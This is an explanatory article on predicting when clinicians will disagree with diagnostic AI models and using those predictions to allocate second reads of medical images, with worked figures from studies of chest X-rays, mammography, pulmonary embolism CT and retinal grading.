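# Predicting when clinicians will disagree with a diagnostic AI, and using the prediction to allocate second reads

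## Disagreement, error and second reads

Given a chest X-ray, a diagnostic AI marks each finding on a fixed list as present or absent, and a clinician who interprets the same image may disagree with its labels. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented case. After a car accident, a patient comes to an emergency department with sharp chest pain and shortness of breath. The AI reports no pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung). A separate model has predicted that the radiologist will reject that label, so the software lists pneumothorax at the top of the screen with a "yes" and a "no" beside it. The radiologist looks at the image, sees a pneumothorax and adds it to the report.

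Here, the AI is the diagnostic model and the reader is the radiologist, or the pathologist for tissue slides and the retinal grader for photographs of the eye. The AI and the reader disagree when their labels for the same finding differ. Disagreement doesn't show who is right. For example, a fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and the radiologist may have mistaken one for the other. To find out, the hospital needs a reference standard, which is the best available answer on the patient's true state, such as a biopsy, the patient's later course or the agreed label of an expert panel. A hospital can more quickly get a second read, in which another clinician interprets the same image. Second reads take clinicians' time, so a hospital that cannot provide one for every image has to choose which images get one.

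### Double reading and arbitration

Breast screening programmes in many countries use double reading, in which two readers interpret every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading with an arbiter is standard in Europe, and single reading is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. England's national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), requires double reading.

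*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) describes how double reading worked at seven British and Hungarian sites. The first reader decided alone, and the second could see the first reader's opinion before deciding. If both decided against recall, the woman returned to routine screening. If they differed, the case went to arbitration, where another radiologist or a group made the final decision. Some sites also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall. The two readers differed on 3.3% of the 275,900 examinations.

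Earlier studies cited by Sharma and colleagues estimated that double reading with arbitration increases cancer detection by 6–15%. A second reader also adds false alarms, which arbitration is meant to remove. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, double reading has raised recall rates compared with single reading in programmes without a consensus or arbitration meeting, and lowered them in programmes with one. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of such meetings at one screening unit. The readers had differed on 815 women; the meetings recalled 312 of them, and further tests found cancer in 40. The other 503 avoided a recall. However, two studies have found that women dismissed at consensus later had a higher rate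 of interval cancers (cancers that surface between screening rounds) than women whom both readers had passed.

A second read is also worth less when the second reader already knows the first reader's answer. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, second readers who could see the first reader's decision appeared to copy some of the recalls. If a programme arbitrates only the cases on which readers differ, a copied recall does not go to arbitration, and the woman has further tests that a third reader might have judged unnecessary. Sanchez and colleagues propose asking the second reader only "Does this patient have x pathology?" and withholding both the AI's label and the first reader's.

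The United Kingdom performs more than two million screening mammograms a year, so double reading requires more than four million reads before any arbitration. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the country's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32% and forecasts 40% by 2030. Over the past five years, complex imaging has grown by 5.9% a year and the workforce that interprets it by 3.9%. AI has not closed the gap so far. Three quarters of radiology departments use it in some way, but among those that use it to interpret images, 13% reported a lighter workload, 15% a heavier one, and nearly all the rest no change.

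This explains the interest in selective second reads. A programme would use a second reader only for images on which another opinion is likely to change the answer, and a single reader, perhaps with an AI, would handle the others.

### Four outcomes for one finding

Selecting images for a second read requires some sign of which ones are at risk of a wrong answer, and disagreement between the AI and the reader is an obvious candidate. Its usefulness depends on how much their errors overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes this point about clinicians and large language models with a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases. The same arithmetic applies to a reader and a diagnostic model.

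| Outcome | Labels when the patient does have a pneumothorax | Do the labels differ? | Cases per 1,000 in the invented audit of Amoei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | AI: present. Reader: present | No | 845 |
| Only the AI right | AI: present. Reader: absent | Yes | 80 |
| Only the reader right | AI: absent. Reader: present | Yes | 60 |
| Both wrong | AI: absent. Reader: absent | No | 15 |

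A yes/no finding has only two possible labels, so when the AI and the reader disagree, exactly one of them is right, and when both are wrong, they agree. (With a longer list of possible diagnoses, both can be wrong and still disagree.) In this audit, disagreement therefore identifies all 140 cases in which only one of them is wrong, but none of the 15 in which both are. A hospital that resolved every disagreement correctly would fix 80 of the reader's 95 errors but would not detect the 15 that the AI also made.

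Fifteen is also about twice the number expected by chance. If a reader errs on 9.5% of cases and an AI on 7.5%, independent errors would fall on the same case 0.71% of the time, or about seven times in 1,000. These numbers are made up, but such overlap is likely in practice because some images are hard for everyone. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on cancers that a double-reading programme had missed. Amoei and colleagues cite the study as evidence that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. This overlap limits what any triage by disagreement can catch.

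Double reading by two humans has the same gap. A cancer that both readers pass never reaches arbitration, so an arbitrator can reduce unnecessary recalls but cannot increase the sensitivity of screening, according to *Breast screening*. Some of these cancers could have been found. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that reviewers who knew the outcome judged 20–25% of interval cancers to be visible on the earlier mammogram.

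When the AI and a reader disagree, one can be wrong much more often than the other. In the invented audit, the AI is right more often than the reader. By contrast, in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a multireader study of children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them.

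Many disagreements involve no missed disease. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* compared AI output with the written reports for 25,104 chest X-rays and found that they differed on 5,289 (21.1%). An external radiologist reviewed all of these and judged that 47 contained a clinically relevant finding missing from the report. Some of the discrepancies were due to wording, as when a radiologist had written "known extensive disease" without listing each finding. The reviewer spent an average of about three seconds per case, so 47 may be an undercount, but even if the true number were several times higher, the great majority of the disagreements would not involve a relevant miss. Stricter criteria for a match raise the disagreement rate. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* counted the AI and the report as agreeing only if they matched on the presence, number, size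 and location of nodules. They differed on 546 of 650 examinations, and the adjudicating radiologist sided with the report in all but two of those.

### Observed and predicted disagreement

If a reader interprets every image anyway, the software can compare the reader's label with the AI's once the reader has decided, and the hospital can send the cases that differ to another clinician. This method uses observed rather than predicted disagreement, so it needs no extra model and cannot be wrong about whether that reader disagreed. Amoei and colleagues recommend a strict version, in which clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's answer and an independent second clinician takes the cases that differ.

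Predicted disagreement is the probability, estimated before a reader has decided, that the reader will disagree with a given AI prediction. An auxiliary model, called a disagreement model, estimates this probability and flags the prediction for extra attention when it passes a chosen threshold. The AI's own label provides some information about whether a reader will disagree. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists disagreed with 15.9% of the AI's positive results for pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) and with 2.8% of its negative ones. The image should add more information, and in *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) have trained a model to predict disagreement directly from the chest X-ray.

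Such an estimate is useful when a decision, such as what to display, must be made before the reader responds. A simpler interface would list only the findings that the AI marks as present, so the radiologist in the opening case would have had to notice the pneumothorax without a prompt and then search for it by name. Displaying the AI's output can also do harm. In a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, incorrect recommendations from a language model reduced physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. When a reader who would have been right defers to a wrong label, both the reader and the AI get the case wrong, and the disagreement that would have exposed the error disappears.

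A hospital may also want to enter some of the AI's findings in the report automatically. Sanchez and colleagues propose this for findings that the AI marks as present and that the disagreement model predicts the radiologist will agree with. The radiologist can still remove them. If the model wrongly predicts agreement, the report will already contain a finding the radiologist would have rejected, and someone will have to remove it.

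A department that plans to give most images one reader and some two, or to send the contentious ones to a specialist, also has to sort the images before anyone reads them so that it can assign staff.

A single system can use both forms. The system designed by Sanchez and colleagues uses predicted disagreement to determine what appears on the screen, and observed disagreement to trigger second reads. It requests a second read only after the radiologist has rejected an AI label that the system rates as trustworthy, on a finding of high clinical significance.

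### Measures of performance

A positive case is one that a model should flag. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all other cases that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are positive.

Sanchez and colleagues report pneumothorax figures for DrAid, a diagnostic model in use at a hospital in Vietnam. Per 10,000 X-rays, 138 have a pneumothorax in the final report. DrAid labels 129 of these positive, a true positive rate of 93%. It also labels 110 of the other 9,862 positive, a false positive rate of 1.1%. Only 129 of its 239 positive labels are therefore correct, a positive predictive value of 54%. Many are wrong despite the low false positive rate because far more X-rays lack a pneumothorax than have one.

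"Correct" here means that the label matches the final report, which a radiologist wrote with DrAid's output on the screen. Every disagreement therefore counts as an AI error, even if the AI was right about the patient. The same figures imply about 120 disagreements per 10,000 images. In only about nine of these, as in the opening case, the radiologist records a pneumothorax that the AI does not. In the rest, the AI reports a pneumothorax that the radiologist leaves out.

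A disagreement model's true positive rate is the share of real disagreements that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of agreements that it flags. Sanchez and colleagues assumed default rates of 80% and 3% for a simulation, without training such a model. At those rates, a model for pneumothorax would flag 96 of the 120 disagreements and 296 of the 9,880 agreements. Its positive predictive value would be about 24%, so roughly three in four flags would fall on labels that the radiologist was going to accept.

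Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, does not depend on which threshold is chosen. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The commercial mammography AI in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* had an AUC of 0.942 per breast, against 0.878 for human readers, so it would rank a cancerous breast above a cancer-free one about 94% of the time.

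AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Calibration is how closely the model's probabilities match how often the event occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 cases a 20% chance of disagreement, clinicians should disagree with the AI on about 20 of them. Halving every probability would not change the model's AUC but would ruin its calibration, and a department that used the halved probabilities to plan second reads would plan for half the disagreements that occurred.

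## Where disagreement labels come from, and who turns out to be right

A disagreement model learns from past cases labelled "agreed" or "disagreed". The AI's diagnosis is easy to get, because a hospital can run the diagnostic model on any stored image. The reader's diagnosis has to come from the report written at the time, new reads, or an expert panel, and the choice affects what the disagreement model learns to predict.

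### Labels from reports

The cheapest way to label disagreement is to compare the AI's output with the final report, since the hospital has already paid for the reading. If the reporting software records each finding as present or absent, the comparison is automatic. If the report is free text, the findings have to be extracted first. Two researchers did this for 650 reports in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used a rule-based language program to extract findings from chest X-ray reports.

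Vague wording in the reports creates false disagreements. In a random sample of 529 mismatched chest X-ray reports, 17.8% contained vague terms such as "congestion" or "post-radiation effects". The program also searched only for findings that the AI had marked and the report lacked. A disagreement model trained on these labels could not learn to predict the disagreement in the opening case, where the radiologist sees a pneumothorax that the AI has missed.

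Replacing the program with clinicians may not help much. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which clinical annotators looked for pneumonia in the text of chest X-ray reports. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.085, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* also relied on report text. To see whether the reports had omitted fractures, the researchers checked 11 cases in which only the AI had found one against a CT scan from the same hospital visit. They chose cases that had a CT and seemed clinically relevant, so this sample cannot show how often the reports omitted fractures.

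The strict matching in the lung nodule study also counted many minor differences as disagreements. The AI and the report differed in a way that could affect the patient's management on 52.3% of examinations, and in only minor ways on another 31.7%. A hospital that wants second reads for disagreements that could affect management should leave the minor ones out of its labels.

### Reports written with the AI on screen

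Once a hospital has adopted a diagnostic AI, its radiologists can usually see the output before they sign the report. Suppose a radiologist is about to call a lung clear, sees that the AI has marked a nodule, looks again and reports it. The case enters the disagreement model's training data as an agreement, although the radiologist's independent opinion was different. The label is the same whether the AI corrected the radiologist or misled them. If the AI misled them, the disagreement model learns to give a low score to the kind of image that most needs a second look.

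The effect can be large. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, per-examination agreement among the radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they read with AI. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* lists the same bias as a limitation, but its radiologists contradicted the AI so often that many of them probably paid it little attention.

A hospital deciding which AI predictions to display can use reports written with the AI on screen to predict whether a radiologist who sees the AI's label will reject it. These reports are the wrong source of labels for deciding which images need an independent second reader. If the hospital later stops showing some predictions to radiologists, it also stops collecting labels for them.

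### Blind reads and expert panels

A hospital that wants independent opinions has to ask readers who have not seen the AI's output. If several of them read each image, the disagreement label can be a proportion. For example, if three out of ten reach a different diagnosis from the AI's, the model can learn to predict 0.3 instead of a yes or no from whichever clinician was on duty.

Collecting study reads takes a lot of time. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 women's mammograms without AI. At the recorded averages of 58 to 81 seconds per examination, those 8,500 reads took about 165 hours. The external radiologist who reviewed the chest X-ray mismatches needed less than five hours. Study reads also differ from clinical ones, because no patient's treatment depends on them and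 the reader may lack earlier images or the patient's history.

Disagreement labels can also come from an audit by one extra reader, which takes less work. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024), 30 radiologists at a British teleradiology company checked 1,315 head CT scans for bleeding, with one auditor per scan. The auditor looked at the scan, then at the original report and the AI's output, and recorded whether they agreed with the AI. They disagreed on 85 scans. In 69, the AI had reported a bleed that the auditor rejected. The most common causes of these reports were patient movement during the scan and tumours or calcified tissue that resembled blood. In the other 16, the AI had missed a bleed, and many of these bleeds were tiny. Each label is one person's opinion, recorded after that person had seen the AI's output.

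On an expert panel, several specialists label the image and then settle their differences. In *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis*, experts who had fixed their criteria in advance still disagreed in their first annotations. One photograph of a very short-sighted eye had too little contrast for them to assess the nerve fibre layer. Adjusting the image's brightness made the damage visible. A reader who saw only the standard photograph could have disagreed with the final label simply because they had less information.

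Comparing the AI's label with a panel's mainly shows where the AI is wrong. It is a poor record of when clinicians disagree with the AI, because the reader on duty and the panel may judge the same AI label differently.

### One reader's habits

If all the labels come from one radiologist, the model can't separate the difficulty of an image from that radiologist's preferences. A radiologist might report every faint shadow at the base of the lung as pneumonia when most colleagues wouldn't. A model trained on these labels will predict disagreement whenever the AI leaves such a shadow unmarked, and most of those flags will be wasted in another department. Testing the model on more of the same radiologist's cases won't reveal the problem, because the test labels reflect the same habit. In the Vietnamese chest X-ray data that Sanchez and colleagues used, one radiologist had read over 99% of the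 images.

Sylolypavan and colleagues measured how far such habits carry over into models, using intensive-care records instead of images. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 records on a five-point severity scale, using six values such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings, so the training data differed only in those ratings, and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another dataset. The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and for the worst pair it was slightly below zero. With only 60 training examples, a few different ratings can change a model considerably, so larger datasets might narrow the gap.

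Taking the majority vote of the 11 consultants consistently produced models that fell short of the best available. Results were usually better when the researchers excluded consultants whose ratings a model could not reproduce well and combined the ratings of the rest. But this risks keeping consultants who consistently apply a crude rule, since their ratings are also easy to reproduce.

*Performance changes due to differences among annotating radiologists for training data* cites advice to test on labels from an independent pool of annotators where possible. For a disagreement model, that pool would be readers who contributed nothing to the training data.

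### Who was right

Studies that report who was right often let a radiologist decide. In the head CT audit, the auditor's opinion was the standard, so the AI was counted as wrong in all 85 disagreements. In the lung nodule study, the adjudicator could see both the report and the AI's output, and nearly always sided with the report.

In the fracture study, which used a separate reference standard, the radiologists were usually right when they disagreed with the AI. In these disagreements, the AI missed 52 fractures and marked 24 that did not exist. However, the study counted only cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted the AI. Five radiologists who agree are more likely to be right than one, so a single reader who overrules the AI would probably be right less often.

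Goh and colleagues provide a better test of individual readers. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and the women without cancer either had a benign biopsy or went two years without a diagnosis. The 17 radiologists were four consultants and 13 residents (radiologists in training), of whom four were senior and nine junior. They read the 500 examinations first without AI and then, after a month's break, with it. The consultants differed from the AI in 319 of their 2,000 readings. In 49.2% of those, the AI was right and the consultant had missed a cancer. Junior residents differed from the AI in 838 of their 4,500 readings, and in 59.9% of those the AI was right and the resident had missed a cancer.

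The paper does not state which session these counts come from, but they fit only the one with AI. Combined with each group's sensitivity in that session, the counts imply that the AI missed 51 of the 250 cancers. This number should be the same for every group, and it is not if the sensitivities come from the other session. The radiologists therefore missed these cancers with the AI's score and heatmap available. They could also see several cut-offs for the score, so some may have used a stricter one than the study did and not considered the AI's result positive.

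The researchers also enriched the set with cancers, so that half of the women had one. This raises the share of disagreements that involve a missed cancer, because a reader can miss a cancer only in a woman who has one. Suppose instead, for illustration, that one woman in 100 had cancer, and that the readers and the AI made each kind of error at the same rate as in the study.

| Who was right | Consultants: study (50% with cancer) | Consultants: if 1% had cancer | Junior residents: study (50% with cancer) | Junior residents: if 1% had cancer |
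|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, reader missed a cancer | 49.2% | 1.6% | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| AI right, reader raised a false alarm | 5.3% | 17.3% | 6.9% | 23.7% |
| Reader right, AI missed a cancer | 20.7% | 0.7% | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Reader right, AI raised a false alarm | 24.8% | 80.4% | 21.6% | 73.9% |

The AI would then be right in 19% of the consultants' disagreements instead of 55%, and most would be false alarms that the consultant had correctly dismissed. A programme would have to review about 60 disagreements to find one cancer that the AI had marked and a consultant had missed. The real figures would differ, since a screening programme would probably set the AI's threshold higher to limit false alarms, and readers may behave differently when cancer is rare. The study's 49.2% and 59.9% are still a poor guide to how often the AI would be right in ordinary screening.

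### Pulmonary embolism in routine practice

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* avoids enrichment because its scans come from routine care. The researchers collected 117,063 CT scans that doctors at one academic health system ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites introduced the AI between 2019 and 2022. Of the collected scans, 53,880 have both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis, which the researchers extracted from the report text. On 1.7% of these scans only the AI found an embolism, and on 1.6% only the radiologist did.

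When the AI found an embolism, the software moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert, so the AI could have influenced the radiologists' reports. They rejected about 30% of its positive results in the first year and about 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or begun to defer to it, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a disagreement model trained on the first year's labels would have predicted far too many rejections in the second.

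The researchers also measured engagement by how often each radiologist hovered on the AI's alerts before signing, and used this to divide 153 radiologists into four groups. The least engaged group hovered on 8% of alerts and rejected 19% of the AI's positive results. The next group hovered on 18% and rejected 12%, and the third hovered on 26% and rejected 9%. The most engaged group hovered on 45% and also rejected 19%. When the AI found no embolism, engagement made no clear difference.

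The paper suggests that the least engaged radiologists bypass the AI and the most engaged find reasons to reject its errors. If so, both groups' decisions get the same "disagreed" label, though only the most engaged radiologists have considered the AI's evidence. But this is a guess based on a correlation, and radiologists who happened to receive more doubtful alerts might both inspect more and reject more.

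Individual radiologists differed from one another far more than these groups did. Five years after the rollout, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's positive results, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread must be chance, because the least busy quarter of radiologists had a median of seven scans each and the AI finds an embolism in only about one scan in ten.

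To see how disagreements resolved, the researchers looked for patients who had another scan within 30 days, and found 1,375 among 35,896. In 48 of them, the radiologist had originally diagnosed an embolism and the AI had not. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that 26 of the 48 (54%) had no embolism. The first diagnosis was not necessarily wrong in all 26, because patients with a diagnosed embolism normally receive blood thinners, and the clot may have gone by the second scan. Even when both had found an embolism the first time, both found one again in only 36% of second scans. In seven of the 48 patients whose first scan had caused disagreement, the AI now found an embolism too, so it may have missed one before, unless a new clot had formed.

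Only 26 patients had a second scan after a radiologist had rejected the AI's positive result. In 17 of them, the AI and a radiologist both found no embolism on the second scan. These patients hadn't been diagnosed with an embolism and presumably hadn't been treated for one, so their clear scans are somewhat better evidence that the radiologist had been right the first time. In eight others, both found an embolism. The radiologist might have missed it on the first scan, or it might have formed since.

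More than 90% of patients with a disagreement had no second scan within 30 days. The 74 who had one were probably those whose doctors were still worried, so even knowing for certain who was right about each of them would not show how often the AI or the radiologist is right in general.

### How much of the disagreement is predictable

Good labels are of little use if nothing known beforehand predicts them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) searched for predictors of disagreement between physicians, rather than between a physician and an AI. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating medical chatbots and contains no images. A physician reads a conversation, the chatbot's answer and one criterion, then marks whether the answer meets the criterion. The data contain 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and the physicians disagreed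 on 22.5% of the cases.

The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in these met/not-met labels, which means few graders were consistently strict or lenient. The criterion, one of 34 that recur across many questions, accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

Only part of the remaining 81.8% is unpredictable disagreement. The statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder includes differences between good and bad answers, on which physicians agree. It also includes each physician's consistent reactions to particular kinds of case, which a model with the right information might learn, and random day-to-day variation in a physician's judgement, which no model could learn.

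Direct attempts to predict disagreement mostly failed. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. A model that used simple features of the text, such as its length and wording, had an AUC of 0.58. Models that used embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text's meaning, did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.485. No two medical specialties differed reliably in disagreement. A measure of the answer's quality reached an AUC of 0.689, but it was calculated from the same grades that defined disagreement, so it would not be available in advance.

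Missing information was the most useful clue to whether physicians would disagree. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas think that disagreement may be easier to predict when clinicians grade standardised images, because the difficulty of the image is a stronger signal. They could not estimate how much of the disagreement is random, since no physician graded the same case twice. But they cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. On slides like these, even a model that had learned a pathologist's habits could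 not reliably predict whether that pathologist would disagree with the AI.

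## Predicting disagreement from the image

A model may be able to predict how a group of readers would split over an image even if it cannot predict what one pathologist will decide on a given day. That split, together with the AI's label, gives the probability that a reader will disagree with the AI.

Suppose that 70% of a department's radiologists would mark a pneumothorax on a certain X-ray and 30% would not. A radiologist picked at random then has a 30% chance of disagreeing with the AI if it marks one, and a 70% chance if it doesn't. In general, if a share p of readers would give the AI's label, a random reader has a 1 − p chance of disagreeing with it.

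If 70% of radiologists would mark the pneumothorax, two picked at random will disagree with each other 42% of the time, whichever label the AI gives. Either the first marks it and the second does not (0.7 × 0.3), or the reverse (0.3 × 0.7).

| How readers split | Two readers disagree | A reader disagrees with an AI that sides with the majority | A reader disagrees with an AI that sides with the minority |
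|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% / 10% | 18% | 10% | 90% |
| 70% / 30% | 42% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rate at which radiologists disagree with one another differs most from the rate at which they disagree with the AI when the image is easy and the AI is wrong. If every radiologist would see a pneumothorax that the AI missed, they would all disagree with the AI but not with one another. A model that predicts disagreement between readers would give this image its lowest score.

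A hospital cannot use the rate at which readers disagree with each other to calculate how often they will disagree with the AI unless it knows whether the AI's label matches the majority's. A reader–reader disagreement rate of 42% fits a 70/30 split, so the chance that a reader disagrees with the AI is 30% if the AI matches the majority and 70% if it doesn't. A model that estimates the share of readers who would mark the finding avoids this problem, because the software can compare that share with the AI's label to get p, the share who would agree with the AI. The chance of disagreement is then 1 − p. This calculation assumes that readers decide without seeing the AI's label. If they see it, some will switch to it, and p will rise.

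### Direct uncertainty prediction

*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method of training a model directly on the amount of disagreement, in order to find patients who would benefit from a second doctor's opinion. Its models predict how much doctors will disagree with one another, and the calculation doesn't include an AI's label.

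For an image that several doctors have graded, Raghu and colleagues measure disagreement as 1 − Σp², where p is the share of doctors who gave each grade. This is the chance that two grades drawn at random from that image's grades will differ. A 70/30 split scores 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42, as before. The formula also works for longer scales, and a 50/30/20 split over three grades scores 0.62.

The score underestimates disagreement when few doctors grade each image. If two doctors disagree, the score is 0.5, because the same doctor's grade can be drawn twice. On average, the score from n doctors is (n − 1)/n of the true chance of disagreement, or half for two doctors and two thirds for three.

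Developers can predict the score for a new image in two ways. In the first, which Raghu and colleagues call uncertainty via classification, developers use the doctors' grades to train a classifier, a model that outputs a probability for each grade. They then apply the formula to those probabilities, so 70% and 30% become a predicted disagreement of 0.42. In the second, direct uncertainty prediction, they calculate the score for every training image and train a model to predict it.

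The classifier route overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two patients have identical images, and only the doctors see the patients' histories. From the histories, every doctor concludes that the first patient has the disease and the second does not, so the doctors never disagree. The classifier's best output for this image is 50%, which the formula turns into a predicted disagreement of 0.5. A direct model learns from the observed disagreement scores, which are zero for both patients, and predicts zero.

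This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The score is a concave function of the grade probabilities, so scoring the average of two sets of probabilities gives a result at least as high as averaging their scores. The classifier route averages the probabilities over all the patients who could have produced the image and then scores the average, whereas direct prediction scores each patient first and then averages the scores.

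Let o be everything the doctors know, x the image and U the score. Direct prediction estimates E[U(P(grade | o)) | x], whose average over all images equals the true average disagreement. The classifier route gives U(E[P(grade | o) | x]), which is too high for each image by the variance of each grade's probability among the patients who share that image, summed over the grades. In the example, the probability of "present" is 1 for one patient and 0 for the other, so its variance is 0.25. The variance for "absent" is also 0.25, and the two add up to the classifier's entire score of 0.5.

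A direct model still cannot distinguish the two patients. If the doctors agreed about one of them and split evenly over the other, the model would predict 0.25 for both.

Raghu and colleagues also give an example with numbers in place of images. A number o comes, with equal probability, from one of two bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each imaginary doctor sees o and names one of the curves, choosing each with the probability that o came from it. The model receives only |o|, the number without its sign.

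The probability that o came from the right-hand curve is 1/(1 + e^(−2o)). At o = 2 this is 0.982, so two doctors disagree with probability 2 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.035. At o = 0.1 the probability is 0.55 and the disagreement is 0.495. Disagreement depends only on |o|, so a direct model can learn it exactly without the sign. A classifier without the sign finds both curves equally likely at every value of |o|, which gives a predicted disagreement of 0.5 for every image. This overestimates disagreement by 0.465 at |o| = 2 and by 0.005 at |o| = 0.1, which removes the difference between the cases, so the classifier route cannot rank them.

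This argument for direct prediction doesn't apply to disagreement with an AI. If the AI uses only the image, its label for a given image is fixed, and the chance that a reader disagrees is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reader gives that label. Because 1 − p is linear in p, averaging p and then subtracting from 1 gives the same result as subtracting first and then averaging. In the example of the two patients, an AI that marks the disease as present will disagree with the doctors on one patient in two, so the classifier's 50% is exactly right. A well-calibrated classifier trained on readers' labels is therefore a sound way to estimate 1 − p.

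Direct training may still perform better for other reasons. In a further experiment, Raghu and colleagues blurred photographs of house numbers and everyday objects and gave each one three labels, with more wrong labels on the blurrier images. Although no information was hidden from the models, the direct model was better at predicting whether the labels disagreed, with an AUC of 88.0% against 75.8% for the classifier route on house numbers, and 85.3% against 79.1% on objects.

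### Doctors' grades of retinal photographs

The main test used retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes). Grades run from 1 (no disease) to 5 (most advanced), and patients at 3 or above need to see a specialist. Most photographs had one to three grades. On more than 20% of them, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

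Only photographs with at least two grades can have a disagreement score, and there were too few of these to train a full image network. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict disagreement from the internal features of a classifier that they had already trained on the whole collection. They built a stronger version of the classifier baseline in the same way. When they trained a small disagreement network on the classifier's final outputs instead of its internal features, the AUC fell from 78.1% to 75.9%, so the final outputs had lost some information about disagreement.

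Models trained to predict the raw score did poorly, so the researchers instead used a yes/no label that counted disagreement as high if the score passed 0.3. On a photograph with two to five grades, a single dissenting doctor pushes the score past 0.3, so the models mostly learned to predict whether the doctors had disagreed at all. The theorem concerns the raw score and does not strictly cover the yes/no label.

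On patients outside the training data, direct prediction had an AUC of 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the stronger classifier baseline and 73.4% for the plain one. About two thirds of the improvement over the plain classifier came from using the stronger baseline, and the rest from predicting disagreement directly.

The researchers repeated the test with the variance of the grades, which counts a gap of three grades more heavily than a gap of one. The variance is Σc²p − (Σcp)², where c is the number of a grade and p is the share of doctors who gave it. (The paper's main text squares p instead of c in the first sum, apparently a misprint, since the appendix has the standard form.) The variance is 0.25 if half the doctors give a 1 and half a 2, and it is 4 if half give a 1 and half a 5, but the score 1 − Σp² is 0.5 in both cases. The best direct model had an AUC of 74.8% for predicting high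 variance, compared with 70.6% for both baselines.

A wrong grade matters more to patients than a disagreement between two doctors. To test whether their models' scores could predict wrong grades, Raghu and colleagues used a smaller set of photographs that typically had more than ten individual grades each, mostly from specialists. Three doctors had also graded each photograph separately and then agreed on a final grade in discussion. The scores predicted whether the majority of the individual grades would differ from the panel's, with an AUC of 81.0% for the best direct model and 79.0% for the best classifier baseline. On photographs that the majority had graded as free of disease, where an error means a missed patient, the AUCs were 84.6% and 81.3%. For the decision to refer or not, they were closer, at 86.2% and 85.5%.

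The researchers also compared the models with doctors on the same photographs. They ranked the photographs by how far an individual grade lay, on average, from the panel's grade, and used Spearman correlation to measure how well other rankings matched this one, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. The best direct model reached 0.682 and the best classifier baseline 0.660. For the doctors, they picked a few of the real grades for each photograph and ranked the photographs by how far those grades lay from the panel's. Two doctors' grades gave a correlation of 0.460, four gave 0.641, five 0.676 and six 0.728.

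The direct model therefore ranked the photographs about as well as five doctors' grades did, before any doctor had looked at them. The comparison somewhat favours the doctors, since their ranking used the panel's answer and the model's did not. The result applies only to identifying contentious photographs and does not mean the model can grade retinopathy as well as five doctors.

A clinic could use these scores to send contentious photographs to experienced graders. But a low score does not mean that a diagnostic AI's label is safe, because the AI may be wrong about a photograph on which every doctor agrees.

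### Skin, tissue and sleep

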